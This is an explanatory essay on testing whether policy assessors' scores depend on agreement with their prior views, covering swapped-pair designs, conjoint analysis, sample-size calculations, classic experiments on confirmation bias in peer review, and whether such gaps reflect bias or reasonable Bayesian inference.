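Bansak (2017), in *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators*, gives the example of a programme that trains local officials and improves public services more in towns with many officials per head. A government can use this result to choose where to offer the training. But if it plans to hire more officials to make the training work better, it needs to know whether the number of officials causes the difference. The experiment doesn't show this, because those towns may also differ in other ways.

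In his notation, Y(t, s) is the score a rater would give with version t and prior s. Let t = 1 mean the restrict version and s = 1 a restrict-minded rater. The experiment estimates

E[Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | s = 1] − E[Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | s = 0],

which is twice G. (In the example, it is 1.0 − (−0.4) = 1.4.) The causal quantity is

E[{Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)} − {Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)}],

averaged over *all* raters. It is how much the preference for the restrict version would change if one could give the same people the opposite prior and leave everything else about them alone. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) contains the same caution about respondents' characteristics, which may be related to how people would have answered anyway.

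The first quantity is usually enough for auditing a panel. If restrict-minded raters score restrict memos higher, replacing them with permit-minded raters of the same kind will change the scores, whatever the cause. To attribute the difference to the opinion itself, a researcher would have to measure the likely alternative causes in advance (employer, experience, knowledge of the subject) and compare raters who are alike in those respects. Bansak shows that this works only if the list of alternative causes is complete and every type of rater includes people with each prior. If everyone from the security ministry favours restriction, no adjustment can separate the effect of the ministry from the effect of the opinion.

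### Varying other features as well

A single pair measures the gap for only one memo. The gap might be smaller for a long briefing with strong evidence, or larger when the author sounds certain. A conjoint experiment varies such features together. For each memo, the researcher randomly and independently chooses the direction of the advice, the memo's length, its stated confidence, its source (such as a ministry, a university or an industry group) and the strength of its evidence (such as 20 past cases or 200). Because the choices are independent, restrict memos are on average as long and as confident as permit memos.

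The usual summary is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, which Hainmueller and colleagues introduced. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the chance that people choose a profile when one attribute changes, with the others held fixed and then averaged over their joint distribution. With scores in place of choices, the AMCE of direction is

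AMCE = Σ [ȳ(restrict, a) − ȳ(permit, a)] · π(a),

where a is one combination of the other features, π(a) is its share of the memos, and the sum runs over all combinations. Taken over raters of both kinds in equal numbers, this is a version effect. The agreement effect appears in its *interaction* with the prior, meaning the difference between the AMCE among restrict-minded raters and the AMCE among permit-minded ones. Half that difference is G.

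G depends on the weights π(a). Suppose the gap is 1.0 for memos with 20 cases and 0.4 for memos with 200. If the two kinds are equally common, G is 0.7. If nine in ten memos have 200 cases, G is 0.46. Hainmueller and colleagues note that the researcher may choose the weights, including those found in real life, as long as the experiment covered the combinations. For an audit, the natural choice is weights that match the mix of memos the panel normally scores.

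Some combinations make no sense. In their immigration experiment, Hainmueller and colleagues excluded research scientists without a college education. A memo that expresses near certainty based on three cases is similarly odd, and raters would have good reason to score it low. The researcher should remove that combination from both the restrict and permit memos, so that the two sets still cover the same combinations.

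Comparing AMCEs between groups is also easy to get wrong, as *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) showed with published studies. An AMCE is always relative to a baseline, and the choice of baseline can create or remove a difference between groups. Suppose restrict-minded raters give 4.5 to memos from ministries and universities but 4.0 to those from industry, while permit-minded raters give 4.5 to all three. With industry as the baseline, a ministry's name adds 0.5 among restrict-minded raters and nothing among permit-minded raters, as if the groups disagreed about ministries. With universities as the baseline, it adds nothing in either group. The paper recommends reporting the plain average for each feature in each group, which would show that the disagreement is about industry. G itself doesn't have this problem because direction has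 only two values.

A conjoint study with five features and several kinds of rater can easily produce twenty interactions to test, and twenty independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false positive. Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments*, explain that surveys are often too small to detect interactions reliably, and compare several statistical remedies. A placebo test can avoid most of the difficulty by specifying in advance a single interaction, between the advice's direction and the rater's prior, and treating the others as leads for later work.

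### How many ratings the test needs

Suppose each of the four cells in the table contains n independent ratings with standard deviation σ. Each average then has variance σ²/n. G is half the sum of four such averages, two of them with a minus sign, so its variance is ¼ × 4σ²/n = σ²/n, and

standard error of G = σ/√n.

A test at the usual 5 per cent level has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), so detecting a gap of G with that power requires n = (2.8σ/G)², or slightly more before rounding. The numbers below assume σ = 1.2 on the seven-point scale.

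| True gap | Ratings per cell | Ratings in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.4 | 71 | 284 |
| 0.2 | 283 | 1,132 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many ratings. A σ of 1.2 may also be too low for ordinary members of the public. In the single-measurement versions of Jordan and colleagues' experiments, answers varied around their predicted values by 0.25 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.5 to 2.5 points on a seven-point scale. Those questions were about support for policies, and trained assessors scoring quality may well be more consistent, but a pilot would give a better estimate of σ than a guess. With σ = 1.5, detecting a gap of 0.2 takes 442 ratings per cell. Establishing that the gap is negligible requires an equivalence test, not just a failure to detect a gap.

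Few panels have 1,132 assessors, so the same people will score many memos, and their ratings won't be independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses a standard formula to illustrate how much less precise this can make an average. If ratings come in groups of m with correlation ρ inside each group, the effective number of ratings is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. A thousand raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of only 0.1, count as about 48 independent ones.

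Differences between raters affect the rating gap less than they affect an average rating, because anything a rater or group adds to every score cancels in the subtraction. The gap itself still varies, since some raters favour their own side more than others do and some questions provoke more partisanship. If the gap varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3, a test with four questions has a standard error of at least 0.3/√4 = 0.15, however many raters it uses. With 25 questions, the minimum falls to 0.06. Having many raters score one memo about exports can therefore give a very precise estimate of the gap for that memo but little information about the gap for another.

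A mixed model takes both sources of variation into account. For rater i and question j, it can be written as

y = m + uᵢ + wⱼ + vⱼV + sⱼS + (G + aᵢ + bⱼ)C + ε.

V is +½ for one version of the pair and −½ for the other, S is +½ for raters on one side and −½ for raters on the other, and C is +½ when the version is congenial and −½ when it isn't. The terms uᵢ and wⱼ allow for generous raters and for memos that everyone likes. Each question has its own version effect, vⱼ, and its own difference in generosity between the sides, sⱼ. G is the average gap, and aᵢ and bⱼ let the gap differ between raters and between questions. If the researcher multiplies C by the strength of the prior, the model estimates how much the gap grows with each step from the midpoint, which makes better use of raters with mild opinions.

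Three or four questions are too few to estimate well how much the gap varies between questions. A study with so few should report the gap for each question and make no claims about advice in general.

### When nearly all the raters are on one side

The version effect cancels in the formula only if there are raters on both sides of the issue. If every rater favours restriction, the only comparison is 5.4 − 4.4 = 1.0, which is the sum of an agreement effect and a version effect in unknown proportions. The agreement effect might be zero, and the raters might have scored the restrict memo higher because it was better.

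A few opponents of restriction are enough to make the formula usable again, but the estimate is less precise. If nine in ten raters favour restriction and there are 1,132 ratings in total, the standard error of G rises from 0.071 to 0.119, and the chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 falls from 80 per cent to about 39. Getting back to 80 per cent with the same mix of raters takes about 3,140 ratings, so it is cheaper to recruit more opponents.

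The imbalance also distorts the gap if a researcher compares the average of all the congenial scores with the average of all the uncongenial ones. In the example, that gives 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94 instead of 0.7, because most of the version effect remains. Calculating the gap within each side and then giving the sides equal weight avoids this.

If no opponents are available, undecided raters are the next best comparison group. If they score the restrict version 0.3 points higher, subtracting that from the restrict-minded raters' gap of 1.0 leaves 0.7 as an estimate of the agreement effect in that group. This estimate assumes that undecided raters react to the wording and the finding as restrict-minded raters would if they had no opinion on the question. Averaging over many questions is a weaker remedy because it works only if version effects are unrelated to what the raters favour,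 but people who know a subject often favour the option that the more believable finding supports.

One-sided pools are also worrying in ordinary scoring, because their scores look reliable. The next table applies the example's averages to panels with different mixes of raters from the two sides. The last column is the standard deviation of individual scores for the restrict version, again with σ = 1.2 within each side.

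| Restrict-minded share | Average for restrict version | Average for permit version | Difference | Spread of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.95 | 4.65 | 0.30 | 1.28 |
| 90% | 5.31 | 4.45 | 0.86 | 1.23 |
| 100% | 5.40 | 4.40 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

As the panel becomes more uniform, its members agree slightly more, but the gap between their ratings of two equally well-reasoned memos more than triples. Anyone who judged the panel by its consistency would therefore prefer the last row, where the gap is largest.

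Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that collecting more judgements doesn't correct a bias among the raters who train AI models, though their paper is about stress at work and offers a hypothesis with illustrative numbers. If a fraction f of judgements shifts by δ, the average shifts by fδ, and more judgements from the same mix of raters only give a more precise estimate of the shifted average. They add that quality control based on agreement among raters doesn't remove a bias that the raters share. When the bias comes from raters' prior views, such quality control can make it worse. In a pool of nine raters who favour restriction and one who opposes it, a rule that drops anyone who often departs from the consensus would tend to drop the opponent.

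When a panel agrees on a joint score, as New Zealand's panels do, that score can hide a dissenting assessor's view. A placebo test of such a panel should therefore collect each assessor's score before the discussion. The test may also collect the joint score afterwards to see whether discussion narrows the gap.

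## Rating gaps found when only the finding was flipped

Since the 1970s, researchers have reversed the findings of invented studies to see whether readers would think less of the same work. Most of these experiments used research reports instead of advice, and several never asked the raters what they believed, so some of their results apply much better than others to a panel that scores advice.

### Death-penalty studies with opposite results

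Lord, Ross and Lepper ran the best-known of these experiments in 1979. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent views on capital punishment, 24 in favour and 24 against. Each student read two fictitious studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding the reverse. One study followed murder rates over time, while the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which design went with which finding, so the group as a whole scored each design with both results, in effect two swapped pairs.

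*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020) reports an exact repeat with 118 people recruited online in 2014 and prints one of the texts. In that text, a study finds that the state with the death penalty had the higher murder rate in eight of ten pairs of neighbouring states. Critics object that a different ten pairs might have shown the opposite, and the researchers reply that they tried another ten and seven showed the same result. The objection and reply would fit the reversed finding equally well, as the stated weaknesses in a swapped pair should.

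After reading the details and the criticism, participants rated how well the researchers had conducted each study and how convincing it was, both on a scale from −8 to 8. The last column shows G, calculated from their average scores.

| | Supporters, pro-deterrence study | Supporters, anti-deterrence study | Opponents, anti-deterrence study | Opponents, pro-deterrence study | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
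| How well conducted, 1979 | 1.5 | −1.6 | −0.3 | −2.1 | 2.45 |
| How convincing, 1979 | 1.4 | −1.8 | 0.1 | −2.1 | 2.70 |
| How well conducted, repeat | 4.02 | 0.78 | 2.25 | −0.56 | 3.03 |
| How convincing, repeat | 4.00 | −0.10 | 0.68 | −1.54 | 3.16 |

Converted proportionally to a seven-point scale, the first gap is about 0.9 points and the third about 1.1. The opponents in 1979 gave even the study that supported them −0.3 for how well it was conducted, so a sizeable gap can appear even when raters think poorly of both studies.

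The experiment is close to the placebo test because the researchers recorded opinions beforehand, recruited both sides and asked about the quality of the work. But the texts reported evidence without recommending anything, and some features of the experiment may have enlarged the gap. Every student saw both findings and, before scoring each study, had to say how far its result had changed their mind, which reminded them of their own opinion. The students also came from the extremes of opinion, but this can't fully explain the gap, because the repeat included people with moderate views and found slightly larger gaps. However, participants in the repeat answered with online sliders, which may have spread their scores out.

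Readers may also be influenced by a study they rate poorly. When the researchers who ran the replication randomly varied how much evidence people read on each side, supporters and opponents both moved their beliefs towards the evidence. The rating gap is therefore a poor guide to how much advice persuades people who disagree with it.

### Journal reviewers and a study of rewards

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent a short manuscript to each of 75 guest reviewers for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted the use of rewards to change behaviour. The manuscript was about whether children lose interest in an activity once the rewards for it stop. Critics of behaviourism thought they did, and behaviourists mostly denied it.

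The introduction and procedures were the same in every copy. One group of reviewers saw results that supported rewards. For a second group, Mahoney swapped the labels and data of two curves on the graph, so that the results counted against rewards. A third group saw no results. The last two groups saw ambiguous results, presented in the discussion as supporting rewards for one group and as undermining them for the other. He received 67 reviews and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 6.

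| | Results for rewards | Results against rewards | No results | Mixed results, discussion for | Mixed results, discussion against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Presentation of data | 4.3 | 2.6 | – | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

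Reviewers scored identical methods 1.8 points higher when the results suited behaviourism. On average, they recommended accepting that version with moderate revisions, while recommendations for the opposite version fell between major revisions and rejection. Scores for the topic's relevance hardly differed.

A typing error in the manuscript gave Mahoney a second way to compare the reviewers. The text described eight children in groups of three, which is impossible, and the table of results listed twelve. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers who saw welcome results pointed out the problem, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw unwelcome ones. Some of the gap in the methods scores may therefore exist because reviewers who disliked the result read more closely.

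Reviewers who saw no results gave the methods 3.4, roughly midway between the other two scores. This would fit a mixture of generosity to one side and severity to the other, but the samples are too small to establish that. In the mixed-results groups, the direction of the discussion was separate from the data, so they resemble a memo that gives reasons for both options and changes only the recommendation. The direction made no clear difference, and the reviewers' recommendations bunched near the bottom of the scale. Reviewers seem to have disliked the ambiguity so much that there was little room for any other effect to show.

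The main difference is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.1 to 3.5 points. (Mahoney prints 0.34 to 3.78, but he centres that interval on the test statistic, 2.06, instead of the difference.) Boudreau, in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, points out that reviewers of the same version also disagreed widely, so a few harsh reviewers who happened to land in one group could account for much of the result. He treats the experiment as a conceptual precursor rather than a precise estimate, which seems right.

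Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' views from their work for the journal instead of asking them. Boudreau notes that some of them may have welcomed results against rewards. Any who did would have narrowed the gap between the two averages. Mahoney recruited from only one side, so the 1.8-point gap may also include a version effect, which a matching group of reviewers from a journal critical of behaviourism would have revealed.

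### Scoring a passage that stays the same

Mahoney's methods scores are better evidence of bias than his reviewers' recommendations. A reviewer can have a sound reason to recommend one result over another, such as its usefulness to other researchers. But the description of the procedure was the same in every copy, so a difference in its scores must come from something elsewhere in the manuscript.

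Emerson, Warme, Wolf and colleagues used the same idea in a larger experiment in 2010. They wrote two versions of a fabricated medical trial and sent one to each of 238 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals, of whom 210 replied. The treatments differed on the main outcome only in the positive version. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, reviewers of that version recommended publication more often (97.3 per cent against 80.0), scored the identical methods section higher (8.24 against 7.53) and found fewer of the errors that the researchers had planted (0.41 against 0.85 on average).

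A test of advice can use this outcome too. Both versions of the export memo contain the same sentence about comparing ten permitted sales with ten blocked ones. The researcher can ask raters how well that comparison suits the question, as well as how good the memo is overall. The answer covers only part of what a panel scores, and raters may not judge that part separately. In Mahoney's two groups with clear results, methods scores and recommendations had a correlation of 0.94, so reviewers may have formed one overall impression and marked everything to match. This would not defeat the test, which is meant to detect whether raters' opinion of the result affects how they score an unchanged passage.

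Emerson and colleagues' experiment is also further from the placebo test because it compared a positive result with a null one, and nobody recorded which result each reviewer had expected. If all reviewers prefer positive results, that is a version effect, not an agreement effect. A null result can also be less informative, since a study may miss a real difference. The restrict and permit memos avoid this problem because they report differences in opposite directions.

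Later experiments have found preferences for positive results of different strengths. *Metascience on Peer Review*, by Elson, Huff and Utz, reports a preregistered experiment in which they placed an artificial abstract among the real submissions to a psychology conference in 2015. Each of the 127 reviewers saw a version with either a statistically significant or a non-significant result. According to Neuroskeptic, in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, the significant version scored about 1 point higher out of 10 (p = 0.039), a smaller bias than most earlier experiments had found. Those figures imply a 95 per cent interval from just above zero to nearly 2 points. Elson and colleagues thought the effect too small to change many acceptances at that conference. They also suggested that its reviewers were unusually alert to publication bias, which would have reduced the effect. However,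 a 300-word abstract gives reviewers little to judge except the result, which could have increased it.

The newest experiment, by Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues (2026), found no preference for significant results. In *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts*, 687 academics and 113 students rated the quality of an abstract about test anxiety from 1 to 7. Academics who read it as a submitted article gave it 3.55 with a significant result and 3.54 without one. Across all 800 raters, the non-significant version scored slightly higher, and the interval allows an advantage of at most about 0.06 points for significant results. However, making the sample ten times larger raised the score by only a quarter of a point, and only three people mentioned the statistical error in half the abstracts, so the raters seem to have read lightly and would probably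 not have reacted much to any change.

In an experiment with about 500 researchers, described by VoxEU, economists instead rated studies with null results 37 per cent of a standard deviation lower in quality. In *Scientists’ perception of pilot study quality was influenced by statistical significance* (2023), scientists rated significant findings as more rigorous and more clearly written. The preference evidently varies with the field and the task. A test of advice should therefore give both versions a finding of the same kind.

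### An expert who takes either side

In the early experiment closest to a test of advice, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010) varied an expert's position while keeping his credentials the same. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, they asked members of the public whether a scientist who had written a book was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. *Why 'scientific consensus' fails to persuade* (2010) describes the scientist as having a doctorate from a major university, teaching at another and belonging to the National Academy of Sciences. He described the risk of climate change, for example, as either high or low.

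The researchers compared people with different social values. Egalitarian communitarians favour equality and collective responsibility, while hierarchical individualists favour established authority and individual self-reliance. The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, gives some of the results. When the author called the climate risk high, 88 per cent of egalitarian communitarians accepted him as an expert, and when he called it low, 86 per cent of hierarchical individualists did. The groups were about equally ready to accept an expert who agreed with them. When he said that carrying concealed guns was highly dangerous, 80 per cent of egalitarian communitarians accepted him, but only 23 per cent of hierarchical individualists did.

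That last difference, 57 percentage points, compares two groups' reactions to a single version. It isn't a rating gap, because it would include any general reluctance in one group to call people experts. Calculating G also requires the figures for the opposite position. However, unlike the experiments on journal reviewers, this design has opposite conclusions of the same kind, with raters on both sides.

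Participants also judged the adviser instead of the advice. Someone who is confident that concealed guns are safe has some reason to doubt the knowledge of an expert who says otherwise, whatever his credentials, but could still admit that the expert argues well. A panel that scores unsigned papers doesn't have to judge the author's knowledge, so its scores may not show an effect of the same size.

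### The average of 51 experiments

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 American experiments with 18,815 participants in total. It included only experiments whose congenial and uncongenial materials matched as closely as possible in everything except which side they favoured. Taber and Lodge's experiments, for example, were left out because the essays for the two sides differed substantially in content. Participants also had to have evaluated the information itself, since someone who changes their mind about capital punishment after reading a study may simply have learned something.

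The average effect was r = 0.245, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.208 to 0.280. It was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference well within chance. This similarity is useful for a placebo test because the earlier method of estimating the version effect relies on it. In individual experiments, however, one side often showed a larger effect than the other. Researchers still dispute whether the effect should be called "bias".

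Here r is the correlation between a text's being congenial and its score. With two equal groups of raters, it converts to a standardised difference by

d = 2r / √(1 − r²),

which gives 0.49 / 0.97 = 0.51. The average congenial score is therefore about half a standard deviation above the average uncongenial one. With the standard deviation of 1.2 assumed earlier for a seven-point scale, that is a gap of 0.6 points.

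Half a standard deviation is probably too high a forecast for a new test of advice. The 42 published experiments averaged r = 0.266 and the nine unpublished ones 0.139, which suggests that larger effects were more likely to be published, although the authors found no sign of this when they checked statistically for missing small studies. In 27 of the 51 experiments, the source of a text changed instead of its content. For instance, the same welfare policy was attributed to Democrats or to Republicans. These aren't swapped pairs, because the conclusion stays the same, but the other 24 experiments had almost the same average, 0.236.

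Results vary so much between experiments that a single one can mislead. Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment produced an r of 0.643, but two unpublished experiments by Lopez in 1994, also with students and research on capital punishment, produced 0.116 and 0.076. MacCoun and Paletz (2009) tested four topics with separate groups of 134 to 171 people, and the effect was 0.012 for gun control, 0.237 for education policy, 0.290 for capital punishment and 0.562 for medical marijuana. Differences that large among similar samples are good evidence that the gap depends on the topic, so a test with only one topic could easily have produced a result at either extreme.

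Few of the raters resembled members of an assessment panel. The closest were the 88 bureaucrats and 30 American mayors whom Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2014) recruited for separate experiments on public policy. The next table converts the main averages and the results from these two experiments. The conversion is only approximate for experiments in which each person scored both findings, such as Lord, Ross and Lepper's.

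| Experiments | Participants | r | Standardised difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 51 | 18,815 | 0.245 | 0.51 |
| 24 that changed the content | – | 0.236 | 0.49 |
| 42 published | – | 0.266 | 0.55 |
| 9 unpublished | – | 0.139 | 0.28 |
| Lord, Ross and Lepper | 48 | 0.643 | 1.68 |
| Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman | 1,466 | 0.339 | 0.72 |
| Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers, bureaucrats | 88 | 0.199 | 0.41 |
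| Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers, mayors | 30 | 0.389 | 0.84 |

The bureaucrats' result could have been due to chance, and the mayors' result barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. These results give little support to the hope that experience in government removes the effect, but they don't measure the effect well.

Ditto and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a comparable experiment could lie between r = 0.003 and 0.486, which is a standardised difference of almost zero to about 1.1. None of the features they checked, such as the topic or the type of sample, explained the variation.

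A researcher planning a test should therefore allow for a smaller gap than the average. For d = 0.51, the earlier formula gives about 31 independent ratings per cell, or 124 in total. A more prudent target is about 100 per cell, or 400 in total, which the formula gives for the unpublished experiments' d of 0.28.

### Agreement compared with argument quality

A gap of half a standard deviation is easier to interpret when compared with the effect of improving an argument. Deans-Browne and Singmann measured both in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*. Participants rated how true or false they thought eight political claims (such as that abortion should be legal) were, and the quality of an argument about each. Good arguments offered statistics or a causal explanation, while bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition.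 A separate group of 49 people, mostly Democrats, had compared the two kinds side by side to check that the good ones seemed better.

Participants did prefer the good arguments. Hedrih reports that agreement had three times as much effect as argument quality, but this ratio comes from the first experiment and depends on the range of each variable. Deans-Browne and Singmann compared the *maximum* effect of belief, between people at opposite ends of the scale, with the difference between their good and bad arguments. The ratio would have been smaller if the raters had held milder views or the bad arguments had been worse, so it doesn't show that agreement makes up three quarters of quality scores in general.

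The arguments on the two sides of an issue also made different points, so they weren't swapped pairs. An opponent of abortion might give a low score to an argument for legal abortion because they disagree with it, or because they know a good reply to that particular argument. By Ditto and colleagues' rule, the materials would be too loosely matched to include. (The third experiment came closer, with opposing arguments built from nearly the same sentences.)

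In their second experiment, Deans-Browne and Singmann tested whether asking for opinions first changes the ratings. Half the participants stated their beliefs before rating the arguments and half afterwards. The order made no apparent difference to the ratings, and agreement again had the larger effect. This is some reassurance for researchers who have to record priors and collect scores in one session, though they should still ask the opinion questions first.

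### The missing experiment

None of these experiments ran the full test on policy advice, which would require a complete memo with its recommendation, a reversed finding, recorded priors on both sides, and assessors who score such papers as part of their job. Lord, Ross and Lepper used matched texts and raters with opposing views, but the texts made no recommendation. Mahoney used experienced reviewers, but all from one side. Park and colleagues' crossed advice included real recommendations, but participants chose an adviser instead of scoring the reasoning.

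None of them used advice about AI policy either, and AI is not among the topics of Ditto and colleagues' 51 experiments. Their last search was in December 2016, so a later study could have run such a test without appearing in their list. Using their average as even a rough guess for AI policy would be risky, because most of those experiments classified people by party or ideology, which may predict opinions on gun control much better than opinions on issues like whether a government should license large AI models.

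## Whether a gap shows bias or reasonable inference

Suppose a panel of policy assessors took the full test and showed a gap of half a standard deviation, the average that Ditto and colleagues found across their 51 experiments. Raters who cared only about the truth could produce the same gap. Most people would still conclude that the assessors were biased, but researchers have argued since at least the 1990s over whether such a gap should be called bias.

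### The argument that a gap is an error

The two versions of the memo share their reasoning, evidence and stated weaknesses, so they are equally good and should get equal scores. If the scores depend on what the raters already believed, some of the scores are wrong.

The argument doesn't identify the wrong ones, because when each rater reads only one version, no rater has contradicted themselves and the error shows up only in a comparison between groups. A stronger objection is that the argument depends on the two versions being equally good. If the writer has done the job properly, they are equally good in everything a reader can see, but they may not be equally good as signs of the work behind them. The export memo reports a comparison of ten permitted sales with ten blocked ones, but raters can't see how the adviser picked the cases, or whether a comparison after three years instead of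 five pointed the other way. They have to guess, and the finding may help them, just as an adult whose bathroom scale reads 20 kilograms will suspect the scale, even if it looks exactly like one that reads 70.

### What a conclusion reveals about a method

A hypothetical rater is 80 per cent sure that buyers advance further after a sale. In this rater's experience, half of all advisers use sound methods, which reach the truth 90 per cent of the time, and the other half use unsound methods, which reach it 50 per cent of the time. Of 1,000 memos on questions of this kind, 500 would use sound methods.

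The rater's view is true in 400 of the 500 sound memos, and 360 of those confirm it. The view is false in the other 100, and 10 of those confirm it by mistake. In total, 370 sound memos support the rater's view.

| | Congenial finding | Uncongenial finding |
|---|---|---|
| Sound memos | 370 | 130 |
| Unsound memos | 250 | 250 |
| Chance that the method is sound | 60% | 34% |

A rater should therefore think the method 60 per cent likely to be sound after reading a congenial memo and 34 per cent likely after reading an uncongenial one. A rater who hoped to be wrong about the export would reach the same numbers, so the difference does not come from wishful thinking.

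In general, let p be the strength of the prior, a the accuracy of sound methods and s the share of methods that are sound. A sound method gives a congenial finding with probability

c = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a),

and by Bayes' rule

P(sound | congenial) = sc / [sc + ½(1 − s)].

For an uncongenial finding, 1 − c replaces c. If p is ½, then c is also ½ however accurate sound methods are, and the rater learns nothing about the method from the finding. The gap grows as the rater becomes more certain.

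| Rater's confidence | Chance of a sound method, congenial | Chance of a sound method, uncongenial | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 60% | 53.7% | 45.7% | 8 |
| 70% | 56.9% | 40.5% | 16 |
| 80% | 59.7% | 34.2% | 25 |
| 90% | 62.1% | 26.5% | 36 |

If raters turned these chances into scores in the simplest way, with 1 for certainly unsound and 7 for certainly sound, the rater who is 80 per cent sure would show a gap of 1.5 points. A rater who is only about 62 per cent sure would show a gap of 0.6 points, roughly the experimental average. Nobody knows whether raters score like this, but inference could plausibly account for a gap of the size that experiments usually find.

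The accuracy of sound methods matters too. Comparing twenty past decisions is a weak way to learn what an export ban does, and even a careful adviser might get the right answer only 70 per cent of the time. The two chances would then be 55 and 43 per cent, half the earlier difference. When even sound methods are unreliable, a surprising finding is poor evidence of bad work, so a large gap is harder to explain as reasonable inference.

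The uncongenial finding lowers the chance that the method is sound by 16 points, while the congenial one raises it by only 10. On these assumptions, even an unemotional rater would be harsher towards the other side, so extra harshness is not by itself a sign of defensiveness.

### Koehler's scientists

Koehler measured the agreement effect among people whose training should protect them from it. Among the graduate students in his first study, the effect grew with the strength of their beliefs, as we would expect from both wishful thinking and the table above.

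His second study used the real controversy over extrasensory perception. The blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (ersby, 2013) describes the design. Koehler posted materials to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, whose addresses came from organisations on each side. Each person evaluated a report of an invented ganzfeld experiment, in which a "receiver", relaxed and cut off from ordinary sights and sounds, tries to identify a picture that a "sender" is looking at elsewhere. The report was either good or bad, depending on details such as how the experimenters randomised the pictures and kept the two people apart, and its result was either positive or negative. Some parapsychologists received a version without results. Respondents answered nine questions on seven-point scales and then wrote comments.

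Both sides gave higher ratings to experiments that supported their beliefs. The effect was somewhat larger among the sceptics, though only marginally significant (p < 0.10). Judging by the return rates of 38 and 30 per cent, about 74 parapsychologists and 39 sceptics replied. That is around ten sceptics per version, so the comparison between the two groups is weak.

Even if a larger study confirmed the difference, it would be unwise to call the sceptics more biased. A sceptic may be 99 per cent sure, based on established physics, that telepathy doesn't exist, while a parapsychologist may be only 80 per cent sure that it does. Under the earlier assumptions, a reasonable gap would be 46 points for the sceptic and 25 for the parapsychologist. A positive ganzfeld result could also come from a receiver who overheard something, and a sceptic has good reason to consider that first.

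The written comments only loosely fit this explanation. Parapsychologists criticised both experiments about equally, but sceptics criticised the well-designed one less than the badly designed one, so they did notice the methods. ersby's guess is less flattering: the sceptics had given a low mark that they could not justify in detail.

According to *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025), researchers have recognised since at least Koehler's paper that people with different priors *should* respond differently to the same information, in ways that can look irrational. By that standard, an agreement effect is defensible when the rater has good grounds for the prior and the result bears on whether somebody did the work properly. Neither condition is guaranteed, and a rater can reason well from a prior that has little support.

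### The dispute over the 51 experiments

Tappin and colleagues criticize experimental designs for this difficulty. Random assignment shows what causes a difference only if the treatment works solely through the factor the researcher means to test, a condition known as excludability. Swapping a conclusion breaks this condition if the aim is to measure political motivation. A rater who favors restriction may find the permit memo's conclusion both unwelcome and surprising, and either reaction could lower the score. Tappin and colleagues make the same criticism of experiments that attribute one policy to different parties, since a party's endorsement provides information as well as appealing to loyalty.

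The rating gap remains valid as a measurement, since the researcher assigned the versions at random and the scores differed. But Tappin and colleagues rule out concluding from it that raters score congenial advice higher because they want it to be right.

Baron and Jost took the argument further in *False Equivalence*, their commentary on the meta-analysis. Much of it concerns whether liberals and conservatives are equally biased, but they also argue that the effect in the 51 experiments is "not, in fact, an irrational bias". They hold that people can reasonably judge new information in light of what they already believe, and that it makes no sense to call a judgment biased without a standard of accuracy or consistency to measure it against.

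In their reply, *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), Ditto and colleagues base their argument on their selection rules, which required experiments to use closely matched materials and have participants judge the information itself. They point out that Bayes' rule combines a prior with the strength of the new evidence but doesn't specify how to judge that strength. Someone who judged evidence only by whether it fitted their opinion would dismiss everything that could correct them.

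The last point is true, but the rater in the example isn't doing that. Sound and unsound methods together produce an uncongenial finding 30 per cent of the time if the rater's view is true and 70 per cent of the time if it is false, so reading the permit memo should lower the rater's confidence from 80 to 63 per cent. A person can therefore suspect a study because of its result and still learn from it. The Cultural Cognition Project similarly points out, about experiments that look for changed minds, that someone who keeps an opinion after reading evidence against it may still have given that evidence weight. This rater, for example, still favours restriction at 63 per cent.

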